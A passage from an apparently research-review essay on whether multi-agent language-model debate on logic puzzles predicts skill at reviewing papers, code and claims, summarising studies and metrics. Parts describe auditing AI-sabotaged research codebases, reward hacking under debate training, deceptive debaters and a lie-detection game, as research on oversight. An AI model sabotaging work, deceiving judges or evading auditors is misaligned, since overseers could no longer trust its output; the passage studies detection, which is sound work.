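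A's giving in also counts as responsiveness, since two teammates supported "knight" and none supported "spy". On questions with a right answer, this measure is close to a definition of conformity. When Pitre and colleagues told agents to agree without evidence, engagement fell by 64% but responsiveness fell by only 31%. When they told agents to ignore each other, responsiveness fell by 79%.

Influence asymmetry can even penalise the outcome we want. If p is the list of the agents' shares of influence and there are N agents, then

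asymmetry = 1 − H(p) / log N

where H(p) = −Σ p log p is the entropy, a measure of how evenly the shares are spread. In the invented exchange, B and C each get half of the credit for A's switch, which gives 1 − log 2 / log 3, or about 0.37. Had A proved its case and won over both teammates, it would have had all the influence, and the asymmetry would have been 1, the worst possible score. Pitre and colleagues recognise that unequal influence can be desirable when one agent simply knows the answer. They designed the measure for settings such as city planning, where each participant has something different to contribute.

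Evidence independence is the measure most likely to catch A. Under the judge's instructions, an agent that changes its position should identify the error it has corrected, and A identifies none. B's reply should also get a low mark for rebuttal precision, because it never answers the point that spies can tell the truth. Both results depend on the judge noticing these failures, though, and the judge may miss B's because its bad argument still has the form of an argument.

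### Did anyone check the scores?

In the most serious attempt, Pitre and colleagues showed people pairs of debates about city planning and politics and asked which was the better deliberation. Their combined process score matched people's choices 70 to 75% of the time, compared with 56 to 63% for a model judge, 51 to 57% for counting consensus, and 50% for guessing. However, the instructions asked people to consider engagement, responsiveness and fairness of influence, which are the qualities the score measures. The result therefore shows that the formulas capture those qualities fairly well, but not that the qualities make a debate reliable.

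Questions with right answers provide more useful evidence. Across 100 exam questions, the combined score correlated with correctness at 0.52 to 0.57. When the first majority was wrong, 74% of high-scoring debates recovered, compared with 40% of low-scoring ones. Part of that gap is built in, because agents must change their answers for a debate to recover, and changing answers raises the score. Comparing these debates with agents that changed their answers just as often while working alone would show how much of the gap remains once this effect is removed.

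The other judges were checked much less thoroughly. Qian reports that a human reviewer agreed with 43 of 50 labels from the judge, but those labels record how much a reply agrees with a message, not how good its reasons are. Zargari Marandi tested a judge on five handmade pairs of comments, each with one relevant and one irrelevant comment, and the judge preferred the relevant one every time. That judge chose between drafts during the debate, and the test did not cover the word counts.

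Bao and colleagues report no human check of their judge, and their results show that its scores can rise with almost no gain in accuracy. On 200 questions about common misconceptions, they added an instruction for agents to evaluate other agents' answers and offer support or counterarguments. The judge's scores rose from 3.84 to 4.99 for rebuttal precision and from 4.49 to 6.12 for evidence independence, while accuracy went from 77.9% to 78.0%.

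TrueMAD itself raised both the ratings and accuracy, with accuracy reaching 79.3% on those questions. Its best evidence for real persuasion comes from a control in which agents wrote three critiques of their own answer instead of receiving one from each of three teammates. Across three sets of questions, average accuracy was 3.2 points higher with teammates' critiques than with self-critiques. Bao and colleagues call the result supporting rather than definitive because each method started from its own set of opening answers.

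They also propose a measure that needs only the right answers, not a judge. It divides the chance that a wrong agent becomes right by the chance that a right agent becomes wrong. On competition maths, ordinary debate scored 0.85, so right agents were more likely to become wrong than wrong agents were to become right. TrueMAD scored 1.96. The ratio can be used on puzzles because their answers are known, and it would count A's surrender as a failure even if the exchange was gracious. It doesn't show why an agent changed its answer, so it still has to be compared with the same ratio for agents that reconsider alone.

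For questions without a right answer, political scientists have a measure that comes closer to shared reasons. Participants rate a list of considerations and rank some policies, before and after they talk. The Deliberative Reason Index asks whether people who share considerations also share preferences:

index = 1 − 2 × (average gap between each pair's similarity in considerations and their similarity in preferences)

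Suppose two participants have a similarity of 0.2 in both their considerations and their preferences. The gap is zero and the index is 1. If one then adopts the other's ranking but keeps its own considerations, the similarity in preferences rises to 1, the gap becomes 0.8 and the index falls to −0.6. Conformity in the ranking alone therefore lowers the index.

*The Deliberative Deficit* (Flechtner, 2026) reviews results from 1,980 discussions among five language models on topics from citizens' assemblies. The discussions matched human ones on qualities such as respect and justification, but the index rose only slightly, and mainly on practical questions. The models also started with about a third of the diversity of views of human assemblies. The index has been tested on 19 human deliberations, but it would not detect an agent that copied its teammates' considerations along with their ranking.

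## Does debate help agents that review or audit real work?

Debate helps some judges but not others on review tasks with known faults. A critic helped some model judges reject wrong programs, and reading a debate helped people pick the true claim out of two. Debate made little or no difference for models looking for sabotaged research. Most of these tests use judged debate, in which a separate judge decides. There is less evidence on peer debate, the kind used in the puzzle study.

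### Errors in scientific papers

Scoring a reviewer agent requires knowing what is wrong with the paper, and one way to know is to plant the error. In *Beyond Imitation*, Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026) planted 1,164 contradictions in 257 AI conference papers, one in each altered copy. A language model first mapped how each paper's evidence, methods and lesser claims supported its main claims. The researchers then rewrote passages at different distances from a main claim on this map to contradict the originals. A contradiction in a main claim counts as the most severe.

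Another model, o3, judged whether each review had identified the contradiction. On unaltered papers, where the answer should always be no, o3 was right 99.9% of the time. In a check of one system's reviews, o3 recognised 86.8% of the genuine detections, so the published scores are probably a little low.

The benchmark compares four review systems:

- MLR, the researchers' own, in which one agent outlines the paper, reads it closely and then writes a review
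- LLM-Review, which asks one model for structured feedback and cuts off long papers
- AI Reviewer, which writes several separate reviews and combines them
- AgentReview, which imitates a conference, with agents playing reviewers, authors and the area chairs who oversee them

AgentReview is the closest of the four to a peer debate, but MLR did best, catching more than 70% of the contradictions in main claims, about four times as many as the next system. Some of that lead came from the underlying model, since MLR ran on Claude and the other three on versions of GPT. When Teo and colleagues gave LLM-Review the same Claude model and let it read whole papers, it improved considerably but stayed well behind MLR. They didn't do the same for AgentReview, so nobody knows how a simulated committee of Claude models would compare with a single Claude reviewer.

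Real mistakes were harder to find. Teo and colleagues also used withdrawn papers, mostly in theoretical mathematics and physics, whose authors had named the error in a withdrawal comment. They kept a strict count of reviews that named the same error and a loose count of reviews that raised a similar problem.

| System | Similar problem found | Same error found |
|---|---|---|
| MLR | 26.1% | 16.1% |
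| AgentReview | 18.5% | 5.7% |
| AI Reviewer | 13.7% | 9.0% |
| LLM-Review | 5.2% | 2.4% |

The most useful comparison is between AgentReview and AI Reviewer, because both use several reviewers but only AgentReview simulates a discussion. AgentReview is ahead on the loose count and behind on the strict one. The percentages are consistent with a set of 211 papers, which would make the differences ten and seven papers, respectively. These differences are too small to show whether discussion helped or hurt.

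MLR, AI Reviewer and AgentReview each had three or four reviews per paper, and a planted contradiction counted as found if any of those reviews identified it. This rule suits reviewing better than a vote does, because a lone reviewer who spots a real fault can just add it to the report. In the puzzle study, a lone agent with the right solution usually lost to two teammates with wrong ones. But the rule also lets false alarms accumulate, and the benchmark doesn't count them.

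Under such a rule, a team can gain a lot without debating. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) describes a benchmark of 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The models caught the first set of errors straight away, and making harder ones required deleting key clauses as well as altering text. Different models caught surprisingly different errors, so pooling their findings worked well. If two models each catch half of the errors independently, their combined list covers three-quarters. A debate between them would have to improve on that list by finding more errors or removing false alarms.

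As automated checkers improve, debate has less room to help them find more errors. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) measured how many known errors such checkers find in policy research. The best found around 30% early in 2025 and about five in six by February 2026. In July, the model Codex 5.6 Sol found 99% on papers with a single error, so debate could hardly improve detection on papers like those. Models missed far more errors in the withdrawn mathematics papers, but Teo and colleagues tested older models, and newer ones would probably do better.

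### Wrong programs and a critic

Programs are easier to score than papers because an experimenter can run them. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) used 976 programming problems with test cases and 120 visual logic puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, where the solver infers a rule from example grids. One model, the proposer, wrote an answer and argued for it. A critic, which was free to agree, said whether the answer was right and why. A weaker model then judged the answer.

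Elasky and colleagues mainly compared debate with consultancy, in which the judge is given the proposer's case but there is no critic. They scored the judges with macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for right and wrong answers. The F1 score for wrong answers combines the share of wrong answers that the judge catches with the share of its rejections that are justified, and the score for right answers is the equivalent for approvals. If 90 of 100 programs are right, a judge that approves everything is 90% accurate, but its macro-F1 is only about 0.47 because it never catches a wrong one.

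| Task | Debater (solves alone) | Judge (solves alone) | Gain from the critic, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B (73.7%) | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | +14.0 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B (67.7%) | gpt-oss-20B (59.0%) | +1.4 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | Qwen3-4B (52.0%) | −0.2 |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro (62.5%) | Gemini 3 Flash (12.5%) | +14.0 |
| Logic | Opus 4.6 (60.5%) | Opus 4.5 (28.8%) | +15.7 |

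The three large gains are statistically significant, although the first fell to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt. In those pairings, judges approved fewer wrong answers and rejected about as many right ones as before. A good critic can give the judge something specific to check. In the earlier refund code, it could name an order with only one item, which the new loop would never refund.

A stronger debater does not guarantee that debate helps, since the code pairing with the widest gap in solving ability, Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B, showed no gain. Elasky and colleagues propose that a gain requires a critic that is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and a judge that checks the critic's objection rather than just summarising it. Neither condition held in the two pairings without a gain, where judges did less checking once a critic had spoken. Because there were only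 five pairings and both conditions failed together, the results can't show which one matters more.

These gains are over consultancy, in which the judge hears the author's defence, and not over a lone reviewer who only reads the program. Consultancy made judges more likely to agree with the proposer whether or not the answer was right, so the gains may partly come from the critic undoing that effect. The critic is also a lone reviewer, and a better one than the judge wherever debate helped. A programmer who trusts the critic could use its verdict directly. The judge is useful when nobody can assume the critic is honest, as in auditing.

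When Elasky and colleagues removed the rebuttals and left only the answer and the first critique, the judges did no measurably worse. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) found an exception while training models through debate. In preliminary tests, letting the first debater answer its critic didn't help an ordinary judge. But when the researchers stopped the judge from reasoning before its decision and held it to fewer than fifty words, the critic's turn improved the judge's verdicts and the first debater's answer improved them further. Longer debates may therefore be most useful to judges that can't work the problem out for themselves.

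Peer debate on code looks less promising, since it made the models in Shu's experiment almost unanimous but hardly any more accurate.

### Sabotage in research code

Redwood Research's *Research Sabotage in ML Codebases* introduces Auditing Sabotage Bench, a set of nine machine-learning research codebases with sabotaged variants. The ground truth is which versions the researchers altered.

The benchmark scores auditors by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This equals the probability that the auditor gives a randomly chosen sabotaged codebase a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen honest one, with a tie counting as half.

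Suppose an auditor gives three sabotaged codebases scores of 80, 60 and 30, and three honest ones 50, 20 and 10. Pairing each sabotaged codebase with each honest one makes nine pairs. The sabotaged codebase scores higher in eight of them, all except 30 against 50, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC doesn't determine how high a score should trigger an alarm, or measure whether the auditor could point to the altered lines.

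The best auditor that Redwood Research tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 0.77, so it would rank nearly a quarter of such pairs in the wrong order. That leaves many errors for a debate to correct.

Yudelson, Oza and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Research Sabotage with Debate & Slopvestigators*, tested whether judged debate helps catch sabotage. Their research note, posted on the forum LessWrong in November as part of an ongoing project, reports little to no benefit from debate over a lone judge. They had more success running many agents in parallel, each looking for one narrowly defined kind of sabotage. This beat the lone judge by about 0.09 AUROC, or nine more pairs in every hundred ranked correctly, but the difference was within noise.

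If a gain of 0.09 is within noise, the experiment could also have missed a debate benefit of that size. The benchmark's cases are versions of only nine codebases, and versions of the same codebase presumably resemble each other, so a few unusual cases could shift the result. The note is therefore good evidence against a large benefit from the debates it tried, but weak evidence against a modest one. Splitting the search is a more natural idea for this task than debate because, like pooling reviews, it covers more ground and doesn't require the agents to persuade each other.

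### Claims judged by people and by models

The code and sabotage experiments used models as judges. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), accepted at NeurIPS, also tested people. The study involved 507 people and 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about little-known scientific and technological developments. One pair is about whether US policy on supersonic aircraft in the 1970s limited an existing market or only supported exploratory research. The researchers wrote the statements themselves and did not have experts verify them.

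Each person chose a statement, read a debate and chose again. In the debate, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one statement, in three turns of at most 100 words. In the consultancy condition, a single model argued for one statement and answered the judge's questions. Two other groups read the debate and then discussed the question, one with other people and the other with two language models.

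| Condition | Right before | Right after debate or consultancy | Right after discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% | – |
| Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% | – |
| Debate, then discussion with people | 52.0% | 63.0% | 62.2% |
| Debate, then discussion with two models | 50.5% | 54.3% | 57.1% |

Only the gain in the first row is statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. That gain also comes from far fewer than 507 people. The percentages are consistent with a group of 92, of whom 38 were right before the debate and 53 afterwards.

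That group started unusually low, at 41%. People who guessed twice would be right about half the time on the second try, so the group could have improved without learning anything. The study had no comparison group that answered again without debating. The other two debate groups started near 50% and gained 11 and 4 points. If the percentages come from groups of 92, 127 and 105 people, as they appear to, the three together rose from 48% to 59%. Debate therefore probably helps people with such questions, but by closer to 10 points than 16.

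A variation tested whether people had learned about the topic or only about the sentence in dispute. For example, after the debate on supersonic policy, a person might be asked whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial flight or a test flight. Accuracy after the debate was 58.4%, close to that on the original questions but not clearly above chance.

After reading a debate, people were right more often when they were confident. In the groups that read a debate alone or before a discussion with other people, 61.3% of all answers were right. Among the answers given with at least 85% confidence, about a quarter of the total, 75.0% were right. A review process could accept the confident verdicts and send the rest for another check.

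Models began with much better answers and mostly gained little:

| Judge | Right before debate | Right after debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only GPT-5.2's rise and Gemma's fall are statistically significant. The larger models had probably been trained on most of the facts already, so the debates had few mistakes to correct and could turn some right answers into wrong ones. Gemma had more to learn but ended up guessing, presumably because it couldn't tell which of two fluent arguments was sound.

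Carro and colleagues suggest that debate may work best when the debaters are somewhat more capable than the judge, but not so capable that the judge can't assess their arguments. That would fit the result for Gemma, and perhaps for Claude Sonnet 4 if its capability is too close to the debaters'. It fits people less well, because they presumably had the largest knowledge gap and still improved. The researchers call the idea tentative because they didn't vary the gap directly.

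They also tried to create room for correction by instructing model judges to hold a true or a false belief about the general topic. Claude Sonnet 4 with a false belief chose the right statement 13.1% of the time before the debate and 8.1% afterwards. Gemini 2.5 Pro, given the same kind of instruction, rose from 3.5% to 20.2%. These judges were told to answer from an assigned perspective but to revise it for sufficiently strong reasons, so their scores may reflect how each model balances conflicting instructions as much as how well it follows an argument.

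### When the judges confer

The discussions after the debates are a form of peer debate, so the same study shows whether discussion helps once everyone has read both sides. Discussion with other people had no clear effect on people's accuracy, which stayed at about 62%. Carro and colleagues also calculated how accurate groups would have been if they had voted without discussion. With a simple vote, accuracy would have risen from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% afterwards, and with a vote weighted by confidence, from 45.8% to 65.3%.

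For the models, the outcome depended on the panel's make-up. Each judge was instructed to hold a particular belief, and one side had one more judge than the other. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, requiring consensus lowered accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. Most of the drop came from panels where the majority started with the true belief, whose accuracy fell from 92.6% to 81.9%.

Without that requirement, judges in the minority changed their answers 25.1% of the time and judges in the majority 8.2%. This conformity did not favour correct answers. In panels of seven copies, minority judges who were right gave up their answer in 16.5% of cases, while those who were wrong corrected theirs in only 8.6%.

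Panels with judges drawn from five different models did better. Their corresponding figures were 11.1% and 27.8%, and discussion raised the accuracy of the seven-judge panels from 58.3% to 64.3%. This supports diversity more directly than the puzzle study does, but the mixed judges also had different personas, including different ages and backgrounds, so the difference in models may not explain all of the improvement. None of the panels reconsidered without exchanging arguments, so part of the gain may also come from taking a second look.

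Discussion should help more when each member knows something the others don't. Prakash (2026), in *From Debate to Deliberation*, tested this with a structured discussion in which one agent framed the problem, one explored options, one challenged them and one combined the results. The 45 tasks included software design, risk analysis and policy questions. The structured team got its best quality score, 9.56, on tasks that required combining partial information, and it beat every other method on those tasks. It scored 5.39 on routine decisions.

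Across the 40 non-routine tasks, the structured discussion beat an unstructured debate by 0.95 points. A single agent produced better work overall, by 0.60 points, and the discussion used about 62 times as many tokens. These points are quality ratings rather than counts of known faults found, so they are only indirect evidence about reviewing. They suggest that a team might be worth the extra tokens when its members read different parts of a long paper or codebase, rather than all reading the same pages.

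### Does skill at puzzles carry over?

None of these studies scored the same agents on both logic-puzzle debates and review work. Elasky and colleagues came closest, with debates about programs and ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, but they used different models for each. Their results therefore can't show whether a team that gains from debate on puzzles also gains from it on code.

*Logic-RL* (2025) used knights-and-knaves puzzles for training and reports gains in mathematics. This suggests that practice on the puzzles can improve a model's reasoning elsewhere, and it might also make the model a better reviewer when working alone. But the gain is in an individual model's performance, so it isn't evidence that debate helps. Training could even make debate less useful, because a team of models as good as Ali and colleagues' best one after training would make few mistakes for debate to correct.

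## What does review demand that the puzzle leaves out, and can a test include it?

A team that debates puzzles well could still review poorly, because review requires at least four things that a Knight-Knave-Spy puzzle doesn't. Researchers have added some of these requirements to logic problems, usually one at a time and mostly without a debate.

### Where the puzzle is easier

A puzzle's prompt contains every premise, and almost every line matters. Teo and colleagues point out that finding a serious error in a paper often means cross-checking assumptions, claims and evidence across the whole manuscript. An agent reviewing the refund code might need a second file to learn whether the list of items includes the delivery charge, and nothing in the first file points to the second. If no agent finds the premise that matters, debate won't help, however well the agents reason.

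A puzzle also has exactly one solution, so an agent that has ruled out 31 of the 32 assignments in the four-player example can conclude that the last one is right. A reviewer that has dismissed 31 suspected faults can't conclude that the 32nd is real, because the work may have no faults, or several.

False alarms matter most when faults are rare. Suppose a team reviews 1,000 code changes, of which 5% are faulty. It catches 80% of the faulty changes and wrongly flags 10% of the sound ones. The team makes 40 correct flags and 95 false alarms, so only about 30% of its flags are right. For half of them to be right, it would have to cut its false alarm rate to about 4% without missing any more faults. Puzzle scores can't show whether debate would achieve this, because the puzzles include no sound items for a team to flag by mistake.

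The third difference is that a puzzle solution is easy to check, which is why having a single agent check its answer and retry may rival debate, whereas checking a claim that a drug trial assigned its patients unfairly may require the raw patient records. Debate's advantage over a single agent could therefore be smaller or larger in review than on puzzles. An agent that has found a real fault may be unable to prove it to the others, which would make debate less useful. But a single agent couldn't easily check its own suspicions either, so debate would also face weaker competition.

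Finally, every agent in the puzzle study is trying to find the right answer, whereas an author may defend a bad paper and a model that has sabotaged code may give an innocent explanation for it. An agent that readily accepts well-argued messages will often do well among honest teammates, but the same habit could make it a poor auditor.

### Clues divided among the agents

The hidden-profile task, which Stasser and Titus introduced in 1985, is a standard psychological test of whether a group can assemble its premises. All members share some facts that favour a wrong option. Each member also has private facts, which reveal the right option only when the group combines them. Babu, Kaur and colleagues (2026) report in *Consilience* that groups of people tend to discuss the facts they already share, and that a 2012 meta-analysis found hidden-profile groups significantly less likely to reach the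 right answer than groups whose members all had every fact.

*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) turned the method into 65 tasks called HiddenBench. In one, four agents must choose where to evacuate a town. All of them know that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to North Hill and that the other two destinations have shelter or supplies. One agent also knows that the river is just below the bridge, another that a dam is about to release water, a third that a truck was heading for the tunnel, and the fourth that a fire has stopped the truck. Together these facts rule out the bridge and the tunnel, which leaves the driveway to North Hill. No agent knows that the others have different information.

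| | Facts divided, before discussion | Facts divided, after discussion | All facts, no discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, 3 tasks | 12.5% | 38.5% | 60.4% |
| GPT-4.1, same 3 tasks | 0.8% | 23.3% | 73.3% |
| 15 models, 65 tasks | 8–22% | 30.1% | 80.7% |

The agents mostly failed to mention their private facts. On 18 of the tasks, GPT-4.1 agents scored 3.7% in an ordinary discussion and 92.6% when Li and colleagues made each agent disclose everything it knew in its first message. The score rose to 80.0% under a less strict procedure, in which each agent shared one or two relevant facts, gave a reason why the leading option might be wrong, and then summed up the evidence before voting.

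For reviewer agents, this suggests giving every agent the whole paper whenever it fits. When it doesn't, and one agent reads the proofs while another reads the code, the team probably needs a rule that makes each agent report what it found. *Consilience* also steers the discussion, for example by asking the agent that has spoken least for a new fact. Across 12 models, this raised average accuracy on HiddenBench from 26% to 83%, higher than the 70% that agents with all the facts scored without discussion. But the method tries several next messages before keeping one, so it uses much more computation than the plain discussion that Babu and colleagues compared it with.

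HiddenBench also gives a reason to doubt that puzzle results transfer. Li and colleagues found that individual accuracy did not reliably predict how well a group pooled its facts. In the puzzle study, Wu and colleagues rated gpt-5-nano a strong solver and gemini-2.5-flash-lite a weak one. On HiddenBench, however, groups of gpt-5-nano gained nothing from discussion and ended no higher than about 21%, while groups of flash-lite reached 39.4%. This comparison covers only two models, and the studies may have set gpt-5-nano to reason for different lengths of time.

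Some tests divide the clues of a logic puzzle instead. In *The Collaboration Tax*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave two copies of a model half the facts each on 32 tasks, and compared them with one copy that had all the facts and a chance to revise its answer. They chose tasks that a single agent should find easy, so that any loss would come from poor communication. All 11 models did worse in pairs on average, and the weakest lost about half their solo score. The loss was smallest on constraint puzzles, the tasks closest to spy puzzles. Agents recovered about 38% of the overall loss when told to base claims on stated facts, question their partner, combine both views and recheck the result. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that their generated puzzles don't correspond directly to real work such as editing code together.

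Sharing a fact doesn't ensure that the group uses it well. In *Rare, Relevant, and Still Wrong* (2026), the model that made the group's decision gave extra weight to facts labelled as coming from many agents. If only one reviewer has read the appendix, the group could therefore give too little weight to a fault that reviewer reports.

A hidden-profile version of the spy puzzle would be easy to build. In the four-player example, one agent could receive the hint that there is exactly one spy, another could receive Peter's statement, and all the agents would see the other three statements. The agent with the hint would be left with seven possible assignments, only one of which correctly makes Peter the spy, so its evidence would suggest that he isn't. The agent with Peter's statement would be left with 16 assignments, but the two agents could solve the puzzle by sharing what they know. Comparing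 this version with the ordinary one would show how much of a team's success depends on every agent having every premise.

### A debater with a wrong answer to defend

Some judged debates already make one side defend a wrong answer, as in the experiment on factual claims. *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (2025) applies this design to a task close to review, in which two debaters take opposite sides on whether a model's response contains an error. However, both debaters are also told to accept valid points and converge on the best-supported conclusion, and a dishonest author would do neither.

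Li and colleagues tested a milder kind of opponent by telling some agents in a team to dissent. With one dissenter among four agents, GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 23.3% to 49.2%, probably because the group settled less quickly on the facts it shared. Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy fell from 88.9% to 30.6%. These results depend heavily on the set-up, since Flash scored only 17.3% without dissenters in the 18-task experiment. They also apply to agents that challenge the group, not to agents that try to deceive it.

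*Beyond Static Truthfulness Benchmarks* tests deception with the party game Two Truths and One Lie. One model writes two true statements and a false one, and other models have to pick out the lie. Each model gets separate scores for lying and for detecting lies. An auditor needs the second skill, which a single debating score would not separate from the first. The experiments so far are preliminary. The game also ends when the detector chooses, so it doesn't show whether an agent could hold out against a liar who argues back.

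No one appears to have tested a Knight-Knave-Spy debate with a planted opponent. An experimenter could give one of three agents the solution and tell it to persuade the others of a false answer, such as that Peter is a knight. In the control team, an honest agent would start with the same mistake. Any additional wrong answers in the first team would then come from deliberate persuasion, and because the solution is known, the experimenter could see exactly when each teammate accepted the false answer.

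### Puzzles with no solution, or several

Models have made two opposite mistakes on problems that may have no solution. The first is to invent a solution. *Recitation over Reasoning* (2025) reports extremely low scores on school-level problems with no answer, because models tended to make up something that looked like an answer. *TSLM* (2026) tested models on combining four numbers to make 24. Given 100 unsolvable puzzles, the conventionally trained models recognised none as unsolvable, while a model trained to write out its search as a tree recognised 97. The conventional models had never seen an unsolvable example in training.

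The second mistake is a false alarm. In *Phantom Paradoxes*, Bae (2026) gave four open models sets of statements about one another's truth. In a simple example, statement A is "B is true", B is "C is false", and C is "A is false and B is true". This set has one consistent solution, in which A and B are true and C is false, although it sounds like a paradox. The models had to classify a particular statement as true, false or undetermined, or the whole set as inconsistent.

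On the 36 circular sets with no solution, 64% of answers were "inconsistent", the correct verdict. On the 108 sets with at least one solution, where that verdict is wrong, it still made up 43% of answers. Since a quarter of the sets had no solution, about a third of the "inconsistent" verdicts were right. If only 5% of the sets had no solution and the error rates stayed the same, about 7% of those verdicts would be right.

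Bae also broke the circles by replacing some references with their values in the solution. Wrong "inconsistent" answers on the solvable sets then fell from 43% to 16%. The models therefore seem to have treated circularity as a sign of contradiction without checking for one. A reviewer agent might similarly flag papers that look unusual. These models may have erred in the opposite direction from those that invented solutions partly because Bae listed "inconsistent" among the possible answers.

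All of these results come from models working alone, and the effect of debate on missed contradictions and false alarms seems to be untested. The spy puzzle could be used to test it with only a change to the hint. The four-player example has two solutions if the game manager says that there are no spies, and none if the manager says that Olivia is the only spy. An experimenter could make a small share of the puzzles unsolvable, ask each team whether any assignment of roles fits the statements and the hint, and count both kinds of mistake. A debate that reduced false alarms without missing more contradictions would be doing something that reviewers need, which a high score on ordinary puzzles can't show.

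### The same logic in a technical dispute

A puzzle can also keep its logic while its story moves closer to technical work. The four players could become monitors in a chemical plant. A working monitor always reports correctly, a miswired one always reports the opposite, and an intermittent one may do either. Rachel's statement that she and Violet are the same type becomes one monitor's report that it and another monitor are in the same condition, so the solution stays the same. A harder version could require technical knowledge that the puzzle doesn't supply. For example, it might describe a switch as "normally closed" without explaining that such a switch conducts until something activates it.

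Changing only the wording of a problem can greatly reduce accuracy. In *Are LLMs Stable Formal Logic Translators in Logical Reasoning* (2025), accuracy fell from 0.51 to 0.24 when the same logical content was expressed in more varied language. The models often translated two descriptions of one idea into different symbols. *When Form Changes but Logic Doesn't* (2026) found that telling models to consider logical equivalence helped little or not at all.

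Some rewording matters much less. Bae's results hardly changed when on/off switches replaced true and false statements. But when formal constraints replaced the statements altogether, accuracy on sets with a single solution fell from 32% to 18%, even though wrong "inconsistent" answers became much rarer. An experimenter would therefore need several rewordings to separate the effect of the technical setting from the effect of one awkward wording.

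*IsoSci* (2026) offers a template for adding field knowledge to the puzzle. It pairs problems from different sciences that take the same steps to solve but need entirely different facts, such as a calculation with the gas law and one with the law for how a solution absorbs light. Nobody seems to have run debates on such pairs. If debate beat a control with the same budget on the plain puzzle but not on a matched version that required field knowledge, its benefit would probably depend on having every premise spelled out.

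None of these designs penalizes checking. *Communication and Verification in LLM Agents towards Collaboration under Information Asymmetry* (2025) divides the constraints of an Einstein puzzle (a logic puzzle about which item belongs where) between two agents, and each piece of information they request or share uses up a move. A spy puzzle could likewise deduct a move from the team each time an agent consults a player's statement. The team would then have to decide which doubts were worth using a move to check.

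### Testing whether one score predicts the other

A puzzle with all these features would still not be review, so someone has to compare performance on the two directly. According to *Line Goes Up?* (2025), few benchmarks come with evidence that their scores correlate with performance on real-world tasks. For the spy puzzle, researchers could test this by having the same teams both debate puzzles and review work with known faults, then checking whether the teams that did better on one also did better on the other.

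A correlation between puzzle and review scores wouldn't be enough, because strong models do better at almost everything. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) cites a study of 591 models on 12 tests, in which the average correlation between pairs of tests was 0.73. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), a single general factor accounts for 90% of the variation in 19 models' scores on five benchmarks. Puzzle debates might therefore predict review scores simply because both depend on how strong the team's members are.

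Partial correlation removes the part that ability explains. The experimenter measures each team's ability by having its members work alone, with the same number of outputs as the debate. If P stands for the puzzle-debate score, R for the review score and A for ability, then

partial correlation = (r_PR − r_PA × r_RA) / √((1 − r_PA²)(1 − r_RA²))

where r_PR is the ordinary correlation between P and R, and so on. Suppose that puzzle and review scores have a correlation of 0.6, which looks promising, and that ability has a correlation of 0.8 with the puzzle scores and 0.7 with the review scores. Ability alone would produce a correlation of 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56, which leaves

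(0.6 − 0.56) / √(0.36 × 0.51) = 0.04 / 0.43 ≈ 0.09

In that case the puzzle debate would add almost nothing to what the members' solo scores already predicted.

Similar tests of other benchmarks have had this result. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) tested whether scores on common-sense benchmarks predict results on related tasks. After controlling for model size, model family and scores on unrelated benchmarks, no correlation remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. *SkillEval* (2026) shows how much the result depends on the choice of control. Its estimates of models' skills had an average partial correlation of 0.35 with accuracy on new questions after adjusting for overall accuracy. Adjusting for accuracy on each of five benchmarks reduced that to 0.135, and adjusting for 38 narrower subtasks reduced it to 0.021.

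A poor measure of ability causes the opposite problem. If noise in the solo tests lowered the two correlations with ability from 0.8 and 0.7 to 0.7 and 0.6, the partial correlation in the example would rise from 0.09 to about 0.32. The puzzle would appear to predict something beyond ability, when its scores were only capturing ability that the solo tests had missed. Each agent therefore needs enough solo trials to give a stable score.

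The number of teams is a harder problem. With 20 teams, an observed correlation of 0.5 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.07 to 0.77, so the true correlation could be close to zero or strong. Distinguishing a partial correlation of 0.09 from zero would take about 440 teams. Published comparisons are often much smaller. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.87 between a visual reasoning test and ARC-AGI-2, but from only six models. By the same method, the interval for that correlation is about 0.2 to 0.99.

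Mixing the same few models in new combinations helps less than it seems to. Six models make 20 teams of three, but each model is on ten of them, so the teams are far from independent and the true uncertainty is larger than the formula gives.

A more practical experiment would keep the team members fixed and vary the debate format. The same agents could work on both puzzles and review with their reasons visible or hidden, with one round or three, and with or without a rule that each agent must disclose what it knows. Differences in ability between teams would then not affect the comparison. If the changes that helped on puzzles also helped on review, developers could use puzzles to choose a debate format, even if puzzle scores were little help in choosing which models to put in the team.
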